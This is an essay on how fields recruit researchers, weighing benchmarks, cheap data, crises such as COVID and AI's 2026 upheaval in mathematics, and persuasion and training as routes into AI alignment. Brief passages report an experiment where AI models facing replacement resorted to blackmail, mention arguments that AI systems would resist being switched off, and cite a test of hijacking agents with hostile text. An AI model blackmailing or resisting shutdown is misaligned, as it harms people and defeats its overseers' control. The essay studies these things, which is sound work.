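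CASP, a biology contest held every two years since 1994, is a better example of outsiders entering a field. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The contest grew from 35 groups in the first round to more than 200 a decade later. DeepMind, an AI company with little standing in structural biology, first entered in 2018 and came first on the hardest proteins. Its next system, AlphaFold 2, predicted most shapes in the 2020 round about as accurately as experiments could measure them. The blind test let biologists judge DeepMind by its predictions, when they would otherwise have had good reason to doubt a software company's claims about proteins. But DeepMind also had far more money and computing power than an ordinary newcomer, so its success doesn't show that CASP would have been as open to a statistician working alone.

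### Many people on few questions

The features that make a benchmark easy to enter also concentrate effort. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) tracked which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most tasks, researchers increasingly converged on the same few datasets, many of which had been built for other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. A handful of universities and companies had in effect chosen the questions that newcomers to machine learning worked on, though newcomers could still use any method.

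Koch and Peterson went further in 2024 and argued that benchmarks had produced a scientific monoculture. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, sets out their reasoning. If researchers need the best score yet to publish a high-status paper, improving a proven method slightly is safer than trying a new one. Deep learning does especially well under this rule because adding data and computing power reliably raises its scores. Several rival approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014, which Koch and Peterson blame partly on the narrowness of the tests.

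The rivals may have faded because deep learning was better. The outcome still matters for alignment, because a benchmark attracts people whose methods can raise its score. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests suits people who train models but gives a game theorist or a logician nothing to work on. If a field with an unsettled central question adopts three or four popular benchmarks, most newcomers will work on what those benchmarks measure, whether or not it is the right thing.

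### Cheaper tools

No study has isolated the effect of benchmarks on recruitment by comparing fields that received one with similar fields that didn't. Benchmarks save newcomers the cost of data, and there is stronger evidence on the effect of lower costs. Economists have studied three occasions when some data or tool suddenly became cheaper for reasons that had little to do with how promising the research was.

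In November 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a $150 games accessory that tracks players' movements. Within days a programmer had published free software that let it work with an ordinary computer, and researchers could use it in place of far more expensive motion sensors. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) treats this as an unplanned cut in research costs and examines how it changed who worked together. Teams had less need for specialists in motion sensing and could more easily involve specialists from other areas. The lower cost was only part of what brought these outsiders in, because they joined through generalists, whose broad knowledge let them see how the device could help with someone else's problem. An economist with free access to a language model may likewise need a co-author who knows enough about both economics and AI alignment to see what economics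 could contribute.

The second case concerns laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. It restricted how academics could use the techniques and claimed rights over discoveries they made with the mice. The NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox in 1998 and Onco in 1999, which made the mice available to academics under a free and simple licence.

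*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice to the papers that first described them. Laboratories that use a mouse normally cite its original paper, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Most of the rest were "knock-out" mice, whose patent nobody enforced. Before the agreements, papers on the two kinds were cited at similar rates. Afterwards, citations to papers on the covered mice rose by about 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% later.

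Most of the extra citations came from researchers who had not cited that mouse before, but such newcomers were already the majority. In an average year, a mouse's paper drew citations from about twelve laboratory heads who had never cited it and four who had. A newcomer may also have been a mouse geneticist who had worked with a different mouse for years. Still, the range of research widened, with more new keywords and a greater variety of journals. The main argument for strong patents had been that free access would discourage scientists from creating new mice, but the published version (2016) found that it did not.

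The third and most detailed study is about satellite images. From 1985 to 1995, a private operator ran NASA's Landsat programme, charged $4,400 an image and forbade customers to share them. The government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. Studying change in three places takes at least six images, so the minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or much less if a colleague already had some of them.

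In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) compared places with many and few usable Landsat images. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with few usable images by 1985. If cheap access matters, research should grow most in the well-covered places. They divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across and found that, after 1995, the number of papers per block rose about threefold in well-covered blocks relative to the rest. Highly cited papers rose sixfold. The absolute numbers were small, since the average block had only about 0.15 papers a year. Landsat papers also increased faster than other papers in earth and environmental science, so a general boom in those subjects cannot explain the result.

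Most of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and from countries outside the rich world. Teams in which nobody had used Landsat before 1995 were the first to study 3,982 locations, compared with 1,965 for teams with an experienced user. The newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to study a new location. Their abstracts introduced more new words too, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.7 for the experienced teams. The figures on newcomers are weaker evidence than the threefold rise because they cover only the period after 1995 and have no comparison group. The United States made the images entirely free in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads and uses rose substantially again.

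One group of newcomers used the satellite images to study a disease carried by freshwater snails in China. They stayed in their own field and used the images for a question they already had. The mouse study's new keywords suggest that many of its newcomers did the same. This produced good science, but a recruiter for alignment wants people to apply their methods to alignment problems rather than use alignment's tools in their own fields.

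A free model can draw researchers into a field without drawing them to the questions that matter for alignment. Google released BERT, an early language model that anyone could download and examine, in October 2018. By early 2020 there were more than 150 studies of how it worked, according to *A Primer in BERTology*, a review by Anna Rogers and two colleagues. Many academics had taken up what is now called interpretability because they had a free model to study. But the review mostly covers what BERT had learned about grammar, meaning and facts, and hardly discusses whether a model might mislead the people training it.

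### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is the best current example of a benchmark that set out to recruit researchers. One of its declared goals is to increase the number of AI researchers exploring new ideas. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the entrant's program must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. Anyone can therefore see what success would look like, which is rare in AI research and rarer in alignment.

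Participation in the ARC Prize was flat at first, then rose sharply in 2026. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about as many as the year before, though the number of papers rose from 47 to 90. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists 8,466 teams, 98,208 entries and 708 papers. These figures combine two contests, one on ARC-AGI-2 and one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the program has to discover. A team that entered both may be counted twice, but even if every team had done so, there would have been 4,233 teams, nearly three times as many as in 2025.

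The prize fund doesn't explain the flat start, because large sums had been on offer from the beginning. The second contest will have brought some people in. AI systems that write code probably brought in more, by letting people who could not have programmed an entry two years earlier build one. ARC Prize also made it very easy to start, and told newcomers that the fastest way in was to copy a template or somebody else's entry and improve it. One successful notebook in the first half of the games contest was built on the official template, and it did best with most of its author's additions switched off.

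Because copying is easy, the number of teams overstates how many people were recruited. Even in 2026 there were only about eight papers for every hundred teams, and some of those papers came from people who had not competed. The teams that published nothing may have spent only a weekend changing a few settings. To learn how many people had taken up the subject, a funder would do better to read the 708 papers, or at least count them, than to count teams.

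Some entrants clearly brought their own ideas. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. It solves 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. The winning score was far higher, at 91%, and work like this would normally go unnoticed on a benchmark with a single ranking, but the ARC Prize gives separate awards for papers. An alignment benchmark could add such awards at little cost.

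Near the top, the contest rewarded a different skill, that of combining existing methods. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 76% on ARC-AGI-3's. It combined a downloadable Chinese model with compression, extra training, faster text generation and teams of agents that checked each other's work. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for the scores. This is roughly what Koch and Peterson would predict, since a late entrant to a crowded leaderboard gains more from combining proven methods than from trying a new one.

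The ARC Prize isn't about safety either, and another of its stated goals is to accelerate the discovery of artificial general intelligence, which many alignment researchers would like to slow down. Its figures show how many people a good puzzle can attract, but a safety puzzle might attract fewer.

### Free models and closed ones

There is no equivalent count of newcomers to safety benchmarking or interpretability. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025. The rise came just after Meta and others began releasing the weights of large language models, the numbers learned in training that people need to run or alter a model. But ChatGPT had made the whole subject famous a few months before those releases, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

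Individual cases suggest that the first researchers to enter a new field already worked on related problems, as Myers's biomedical results would lead us to expect. AgentDojo (2024), a widely used test of whether hostile text can hijack an AI agent, came from computer-security researchers at ETH Zurich who had studied attacks on machine learning for years. Free tools make it easier to start, but a scientist's existing work still has to be close enough to the problem for them to want to work on it.

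A study like the one on mice could give better evidence. In 2024 Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. These tools break a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret, and training them had taken more computing power than most universities could spare. An analyst could count how many authors of interpretability papers on Gemma 2 were new to the field, and compare that with papers on an open model of similar size that had no such tools. To learn anything about alignment, the analyst would also have to record what the newcomers used the tools for.

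Academics can now do more with modest equipment than they could a few years ago. Frieder's system had to run on hardware a university department could afford. One contest allowed four mid-range graphics processors for twelve hours, and the other allowed a single more powerful one for nine hours. Its model had 176 billion parameters and would not normally fit, so he removed parts of it and stored the rest at lower precision. The system scored 76% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, in the same range as the best commercial models. Faisal reports 81% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra under standard conditions. The scores come from different sets of games, and Frieder had tuned his system for this one contest, but they still show that academics with small budgets can compete on some problems.

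But that was only what it took to run the finished system. Developing it, including the extra training, would have taken much more. And a logician who has just become curious about alignment is unlikely to know how to compress a 176-billion-parameter model.

Limited access is a bigger obstacle than cost. Some alignment questions concern the most capable models, whose weights companies keep private. Outsiders can prompt these models and read their answers, which is enough for many benchmarks but not for finding out whether a model's internal reasoning matches what it writes, or whether retraining removes a bad behavior or only hides it. A professor can study these questions on an open model, but the closed model might not share its weaknesses and might have others. The company can also withdraw a model halfway through a study. Even a simple score can depend on how much access the tester has.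 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of 70% when software from its provider let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

Funders such as the Alignment Project have removed part of the obstacle by supplying computing power. Allocating it to newcomers by lottery would show how many of them stay away because they lack it. Only AI companies can provide access to their frontier models. If they don't, free tools will draw most newcomers toward questions they can study with open models, and the questions that need a frontier model will be left to the companies' own staff.

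### Benchmark entrants and alignment researchers

Suppose a new benchmark measures how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and 300 people with no earlier work on safety enter it, each writing a paper that counts as alignment research. Some might care about alignment, while others might care about leaderboards and have picked this one because it was new and uncrowded. Both groups behave the same way while the benchmark is in use.

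Once somebody solves the benchmark, researchers who came for the leaderboard move to the next one, whatever its subject, while those who came to care about supervision take up a related problem, perhaps one without a score. So an analyst would wait until two years after the benchmark stopped being competitive and count how many of the 300 researchers had published on a different safety problem, using different data. Suppose 45 had, or 15%. Some of them would have moved into safety anyway, so the analyst would also follow 300 similar researchers who had entered an unrelated benchmark in the same year. If 12% of those had moved into safety, the analyst could attribute about nine of the 45 to the benchmark.

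The ARC Prize offers a chance to practise checking whether a contest draws people to a subject. Its organisers have ended the ARC-AGI-2 contest and plan a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. If many of the 2026 entrants go on to study abstract reasoning in other settings, the contest has brought people to the subject, whereas if they only reappear at the new benchmark, they are following the contest.

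Another, earlier sign is that an entrant shows a model can top a safety benchmark through general capability alone and still be unsafe. This probably makes the entrant's own next paper harder to publish, but it means they have understood what the benchmark was for.

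## Crises and shrinking home fields

Recruiters can offer grants, prizes or benchmarks, but researchers also change topic because of events that nobody planned as recruitment, such as a pandemic, a rush of new competitors, or a machine that begins to do their work. These events can move far more people than a funding call. To benefit from one, an alignment funder would need to know where researchers go and whether they stay.

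### COVID-19

*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021) reports that 720,801 people in Scopus, a large database of scientific publications, had published on COVID-19 by August 2021. They were over 7% of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. Among the 3.9 million recent authors with at least five full papers in their careers, 9.3%, or about 360,000, had published on the disease.

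Most of them already worked on something close to the disease. 37% of specialists in emergency and critical care published on COVID-19, as did 32% of virologists and 22% of surgeons. In physics and astronomy the rate was only 1.7%. This fits Myers's finding that scientists mainly answer calls near their own work. But 1.7% of physicists and astronomers is 5,364 people, about nine times the number of technical staff that AI safety organisations had in September 2025. (The comparison flatters COVID-19 research, since a single paper takes much less commitment than a job.)

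Eminent scientists took up COVID-19 research at least as readily as others. Among active researchers in the top 2% of their subfield by citations, 18.7% published on COVID-19, twice the rate for experienced authors in general. Part of the difference may arise simply because eminent scientists write more papers and have more co-authors, which gives them more chances to appear on a COVID-19 paper. Still, the result suggests that well-established researchers do sometimes change what they work on.

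It is less clear how far these scientists moved. For 28% of the authors, most of their COVID-19 work fell outside the three subfields where they had published most often. Ioannidis and colleagues mention a solar cell expert who published on the epidemiology of infections among healthcare workers. Other moves were much smaller. A surgeon who wrote about operating during a pandemic had a new subject but needed few new skills, and almost any specialist could write about how the pandemic had affected their work. Letters, notes and editorials also made up more than a fifth of the publications.

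Ioannidis and colleagues could not tell from the count whether scientists had abandoned earlier work or added COVID-19 to it. Lockdowns had suspended some research, so a scientist with a closed laboratory could write about the pandemic without setting much other work aside. Governments and other funders had also committed about $14 billion to research on the disease, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the crisis from that of the money.

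The count ended during the pandemic, so it cannot show how many of these people later left, but earlier epidemics give some indication. The number of authors publishing on H1N1, or swine flu, peaked at about 14,000 in 2011, two years after that pandemic began. The number for Zika peaked in 2017, a year after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. Papers appear some time after the research is done, so many scientists had probably stopped taking on new projects as soon as the alarm faded.

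The later peaks are less reliable because the comparison included only authors who had published five full papers by 2020, so it missed many younger scientists who had entered a subject in the few years before that. This may be why the numbers for HIV and tuberculosis also peaked in 2016, even though neither disease had gone away. The problem matters much less for the swine flu peak, which came earlier.

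About 245,000 experienced authors published on COVID-19 for the first time in 2020, whereas HIV never drew more than 18,000 new authors in a year. Even if nine in ten of those COVID-19 authors left, the rest would outnumber the new authors in HIV's peak year. An analyst could estimate how many stayed by checking what share of each 2020 entrant's papers still concerned the disease five years later.

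The pandemic shows that scientists can respond to an emergency within months, without fellowships or years of persuasion, and some people in alignment might expect an AI disaster to draw researchers in the same way. But virologists didn't need convincing that the virus existed, and critical-care doctors had patients to study from the first week. After an AI disaster, a complexity theorist might be just as alarmed and still have no idea what to work on. The first arrivals would probably be computer-security and machine-learning researchers, who could start with the methods they already had. Their hurried work might also be poor, as Ioannidis and colleagues suspect much of the COVID-19 literature was.

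### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

Researchers can also leave a topic because working conditions in it have worsened. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West and was much stronger in some fields than in others. The émigrés therefore entered some areas of American mathematics in large numbers and others hardly at all, and this pattern had little to do with what American mathematicians wanted.

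The arrival of émigré mathematicians could have affected the Americans in two opposite ways. The newcomers brought theorems and techniques that few people in the West knew, which might have made their fields more exciting and attracted others. But they also competed for the same jobs, journal pages and solvable problems. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) found that the second effect was stronger, and that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received large numbers of émigrés. Borjas and Doran attribute this to diminishing returns, where each person gets less out of a set of questions as more people work on it.

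So established researchers will change topic without a grant to pay for it, if their old topic gets bad enough. But the study tracked movement between parts of mathematics, where the migrants' training still counted and the same journals and departments would judge them. It is evidence that a crowded field pushes people out, but not that they would move to a distant field with few permanent jobs.

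AI is now putting similar pressure on mathematicians, but changing specialty may give them only a short reprieve. Americans in fields full of émigrés could move to less crowded ones, whereas in 2026 AI systems settled major questions in discrete geometry, algebra and the theory of fluids within about four months. This makes mathematicians more likely to leave mathematics altogether. It also makes alignment a less obvious refuge, because its theoretical side is largely mathematics that the same AI systems can do.

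The Soviet case also suggests that a large influx of newcomers could drive out some existing alignment researchers if the field has only a few good problems at any one time. Crowding shouldn't matter much yet if, as most recruiters believe, alignment has plenty of problems and too few people.

### What Fields medallists do next

Mathematicians also move into new fields when the pressure on them eases. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, goes to two to four people every four years, all aged about 40 or younger. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared the winners with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less and were more likely to take up subjects unrelated to their earlier work.

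*Prizes and Productivity*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes about half of the fall in output to this experimentation, since a paper in an unfamiliar field takes longer to prepare. The missing papers are another measure of what researchers lose by changing topic, which Myers estimated in dollars of expected funding. The medallists could accept this loss because their reputations were secure and they had no reason to worry about a slow year.

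Borjas and Doran warn that other prizes may work differently, because the Fields Medal comes unusually early in a career. Someone who won a prize at 65 would have less time to learn a new subject. The finding also seems at odds with the growth that Jin and colleagues found in prizewinning topics, though a medal may draw other people to a topic just as its winner is losing interest in it.

There are too few medallists to fill a field, but the reason they move is useful to recruiters because it applies to other researchers too. A newly tenured professor, or one who has just finished a ten-year project, also has some freedom to publish less for a while. A postdoctoral researcher who needs three papers before the next job application doesn't, however worried they are about AI.

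### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has since become a test of what happens when a home field comes under pressure. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, said in the central lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 24 July 2026 that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*). Days earlier, an AI system had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In September, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

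The best data on how younger mathematicians reacted come from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey by three MIT researchers (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). Between 17 September and 8 October, they collected answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered the question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said their chance of doing so had fallen over the previous couple of months.

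This percentage describes the people who answered, and nobody knows how well they represent young mathematicians. Brandenberger's team asked colleagues at other universities to forward the survey, and it also spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences. People who were very worried about AI had more reason to respond. Most respondents were in the United States. Collecting more answers in the same way would not have fixed these problems, and the researchers themselves caution against treating the survey as rigorous data collection.

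Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems, so the mood may have worsened since. The 69.9% also includes any decrease, so a student whose chance of staying dropped from 95% to 90% counts the same as one who has started applying for other jobs.

The survey did not ask where people would go if they left, but it did invite comments, and Brandenberger and colleagues printed a random half of them. Among these, only one respondent named AI safety as a possible destination, and would consider the move after becoming "sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and only with some confidence of making a difference. Another was thinking of studying something more applied, and a third planned to carry on with mathematics until forced out.

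Several others were clearly frightened of AI but did not mention changing careers. One compared worrying about the future of mathematics to a dinosaur worrying that the approaching meteor will spoil a trip to the beach. Another found it hard to care whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years when there might be no people left to do it. Recruiters would not need to explain the danger to these respondents, and any who stay in their current field will do so for reasons other than a lack of worry.

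The comments suggest some other reasons. Many respondents chose mathematics because they enjoy working things out for themselves, and they dislike watching an AI do it for them, which would also happen in alignment theory. One respondent had dropped at least two projects because AI might solve a publicly known conjecture before a person could, and published lists of alignment problems would raise the same fear. Others distrusted the AI companies so much that they would not use the companies' products. They might balk at a grant from a fund that OpenAI and Anthropic support, even one meant to make AI safer.

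A reporter for Understanding AI, however, spoke with more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress, from prominent professors to students about to start graduate school, and was surprised that many were optimistic. His sample was smaller than the MIT one and no more random, and he did the interviews before the results of August and September. Both accounts could easily be right about the people they covered.

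### Jacob Tsimerman's move

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal at the July congress, is the most famous mathematician to turn to AI safety so far. Cohen (2026) recounts in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* that someone asked the four winners after the ceremony what they would do next. One would keep working on partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea. Tsimerman said he was going to OpenAI. He took leave from Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI.

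In September Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors at a time to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with people who build advanced AI, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. By 30 November he was making his case to the general public in *Time* magazine. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, argued that mathematics is critical to rigorously understanding the foundations of a technology.

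He closely fits the pattern that Borjas and Doran found, but the medal may not explain his move, because he had been heading toward AI safety for years. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that he had watched AI with growing concern over the past decade. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all of humanity. He had also stopped taking graduate students who were not engaging with AI, because he was not sure that mathematics had a future.

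In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that he had once tried to solve, so the pressure on his field was also personal. He had a long-standing fear of AI, a home field in upheaval and, from July, the freedom that comes with a medal. One case can't show which mattered most. The fear came before the medal, and the medal probably had more effect on when he moved and how much attention the move got than on which field he chose.

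His institute is also an imperfect example of researchers moving without a funder, because it started with $10 million from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder that also helped pay for the American safety grants of 2023. If thirty professors turn up in January, some will have come because AI has shaken mathematics, and others for the offer of a well-organised semester with a Fields medallist.

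The institute's design removes several obstacles that keep professors in their old subjects. A visitor doesn't have to resign a chair or move a laboratory. Be Giant describes seminars, working groups and guest lectures, much like those of an ordinary mathematics department, and Tsimerman plans to bring visitors up to speed quickly on existing theories. When speed matters, the institute will skip peer review and publish through lecture notes or blogs. That suits a tenured professor better than a postdoc, whose next employer will look for papers.

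If MAISI filled every place for four semesters, 120 professors would pass through it, nearly as many as the roughly 130 people who did technical safety research in university groups in September 2025. But the professors would be visitors, and some would return to number theory or another home field after a few months on alignment.

Mathematicians had shown interest in AI safety before the shocks of 2026. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November and December 2025, and its announcement, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, said that many mathematicians already wanted to contribute. The organisers had an incentive to say so, but some of the people who move into alignment in 2027 will have wanted to since at least 2025.

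### Other places to go

Mathematicians who give up on academic careers don't necessarily move into alignment. They have other offers, and the most tempting probably come from AI companies, which Cohen describes as "raiding universities" for talent. Howlett reports that several of these companies have made mathematics their top priority because they think success there will persuade investors that they are close to superintelligence. They therefore have an obvious use for people who can pose hard problems and check a model's proofs.

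Most of that work makes AI more capable. Neither journalist says how many mathematicians the companies have hired, or how many of those work on safety. The upheaval in mathematics may well have helped the companies' capabilities teams more than alignment so far.

Meanwhile, the profession is trying to keep its people. In October the Simons Foundation (2026), a major private funder of mathematics, launched a $15 million programme to help mathematicians navigate the rise of AI in their field. The programme is 50% larger than MAISI's first grant and supports people who adapt within mathematics. If it makes staying more bearable, fewer people will look for work in other fields. It could also unintentionally help alignment, since a mathematician who learns how AI systems work in order to use them is closer to being able to study them.

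In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, list AI safety among the promising sources of employment for mathematicians. They give this as one of several reasons why society will still need the profession. They also point to teaching, the need for people who can interpret what AI discovers, and endowments that universities generally cannot spend on anything else. A student worried about the future of mathematics would find at least as much reason in the paper to stay as to move into alignment.

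Thirty-two mathematicians at a Harvard meeting reached a similar position later that month. They called for partnerships with industry and government to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They also wanted universities and funding agencies to prioritize students and early-career mathematicians. If funders follow that advice, they will ease the pressure on the group most likely to leave.

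### What would show a real flow

Alignment may gain few researchers even if 70% of young mathematicians are less likely to stay. Suppose 1,000 people finish doctorates in mathematics each year, and the number who leave academia rises from 300 to 500. If 2% of leavers go into alignment both before and after, the 200 extra leavers add only four people to its yearly intake, which rises from six to ten. If the share who join capabilities teams meanwhile rises from 5% to 15%, those teams' yearly intake rises from 15 to 75.

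These numbers are invented. Getting real ones would require following a whole cohort, including the people who never answer surveys about AI. Departments could list everyone who finished a doctorate or a postdoc in, say, 2024 and in 2027, and record what each person was doing a year later. The records would have to separate alignment from other work at AI companies, since a job title at OpenAI or Anthropic may not show which kind of work a person does. Checking again after three years would show who had stayed.

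A clear rise between the two cohorts would not by itself show that trouble in mathematics caused it, because public worry about AI and funding for alignment have grown over the same period. To separate these explanations, an analyst could follow Borjas and Doran's work on the émigrés, which compared crowded fields with uncrowded ones, and compare the parts of mathematics where AI has solved the most problems with the parts it has hardly touched. If 3% of young combinatorialists moved into alignment but only 1% of people in a quieter specialty did, pressure in the home field would be a likely cause. If both rates were 3%, general alarm about AI or better funding would be a more plausible explanation.

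The comparison will get harder with time, because AI may soon disrupt every specialty and leave no quiet ones to compare with. Combinatorics also has more in common with computer science than many other branches of mathematics do, so its researchers may find alignment easier to enter for reasons unrelated to pressure. An analyst would therefore also need the rates from before 2026 to see whether the gap had widened.

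MAISI could collect some of this evidence itself by asking every applicant when they first thought of working on AI safety, and what they would do with the semester if they didn't get a place. The dates would distinguish people like Tsimerman, who had worried for years, from those prompted to move by the events of 2026. Two years later, the institute could look at what the visitors and the unsuccessful applicants were publishing. It would have to include lecture notes and blog posts as well as papers, since it encourages visitors to publish that way.

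## Persuasion, training and mentoring

Persuasion can change what researchers believe and leave their work as it was, as the frightened young mathematicians in the MIT survey suggest.

### What an hour of argument changes

The most detailed evidence dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) describes interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both.

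Five to six months later Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 15%, or about 12 people, said it had led them to do anything new at work, and none of them had told Gates during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of persuasion, because the researchers were reporting to the person who had tried to persuade them, there was no comparison group, and a "new action" could be much smaller than a new research topic. An hour of argument evidently changes many researchers' stated beliefs, but there is little evidence that it leads them to change research topics.

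Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments, so the share among all 97 was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific question or some incentive. Others said that it wasn't their problem, or that they would need to see the risks in existing systems. Gates came to think that researchers had heard a narrower question, which was whether they had room for an alignment project related to their current research. Myers found something similar when he studied which funding calls biomedical scientists answered.

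Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to Gates's two arguments, which is some evidence against Hendrycks's view that leading researchers tended to dismiss warnings. But the correlation was modest, and Gates examined many correlations without adjusting for how many there were.

In a small study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns also asked about 28 randomly chosen authors from machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductory readings and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. They most liked Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts, *More is Different for AI*, and least liked Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI systems that seek power. Gates notes that Carlsmith's talk is popular with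 effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that has supplied many alignment researchers. People already in the field may therefore be poor judges of what to send to people outside it.

But people can like a reading because it avoids the difficult subject. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk until part of its last post, and that an article on another subject could have won. A recruiter who chose readings by these ratings might send out a pleasant introduction to machine learning with little about AI risk.

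Some of the objections from 2022 are also weaker now. Researchers who wanted evidence from existing systems now have an experiment by fellows at Anthropic, who put 16 leading models in simulated companies and let them send emails on their own. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

Lack of interest no longer seems to be the main obstacle. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, many interested mathematicians lacked "a clear entry point" in 2025. MATS, the largest alignment fellowship, received 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's records. People who apply already want to do the work, so it is more useful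 to ask what training does for them.

### Doctors who wanted to avoid Vietnam

The best evidence on training comes from a side effect of the Vietnam War draft. The United States drafted most of its new doctors, at one point about 6,000 of the 9,000 who graduated each year. A doctor could meet the obligation by spending two or three years in the laboratories of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), working under an experienced scientist. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, said he went there "because I didn't have any choice". Many of the applicants would never have considered research otherwise.

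*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975, passed a first screening and went to the NIH for interviews. It compared the 1,929 who joined with the 1,146 who did not. Historians had believed that the unsuccessful applicants' records were destroyed, so this comparison became possible only when an archivist found boxes of them in 2015.

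After training, 69% of those who had been to the NIH took research-focused jobs, compared with 46% of the others. The NIH group had started with better records, including more student publications. Once Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the programme appeared to raise the chance of a research-focused job by 15 to 21 percentage points and the number of papers over a career by more than 60%. The revised abstract describes participants as twice as likely to choose a research-focused position, a larger effect than the 2019 figures show.

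The interviewers might have spotted determination or talent that the records don't show. Azoulay and colleagues hoped to solve this problem with the draft lottery, which gave men call-up numbers at random, but a doctor's number did not predict whether he joined. They argue instead that short interviews are a poor way to identify future scientists. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place partly because he had studied literature and his interviewer was married to a poet. The effect was also at least as large among applicants who had never published anything, and the interviewers had little information about them.

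The programme affected what the doctors studied as well as whether they did research. Techniques from molecular biology appeared in 26% of the NIH group's later papers and 16% of the unsuccessful applicants'. Many unsuccessful applicants had trained in research elsewhere, and their total training was only about seven months shorter on average. So the difference seems to come more from what the doctors learned at the NIH, and who taught them, than from longer training.

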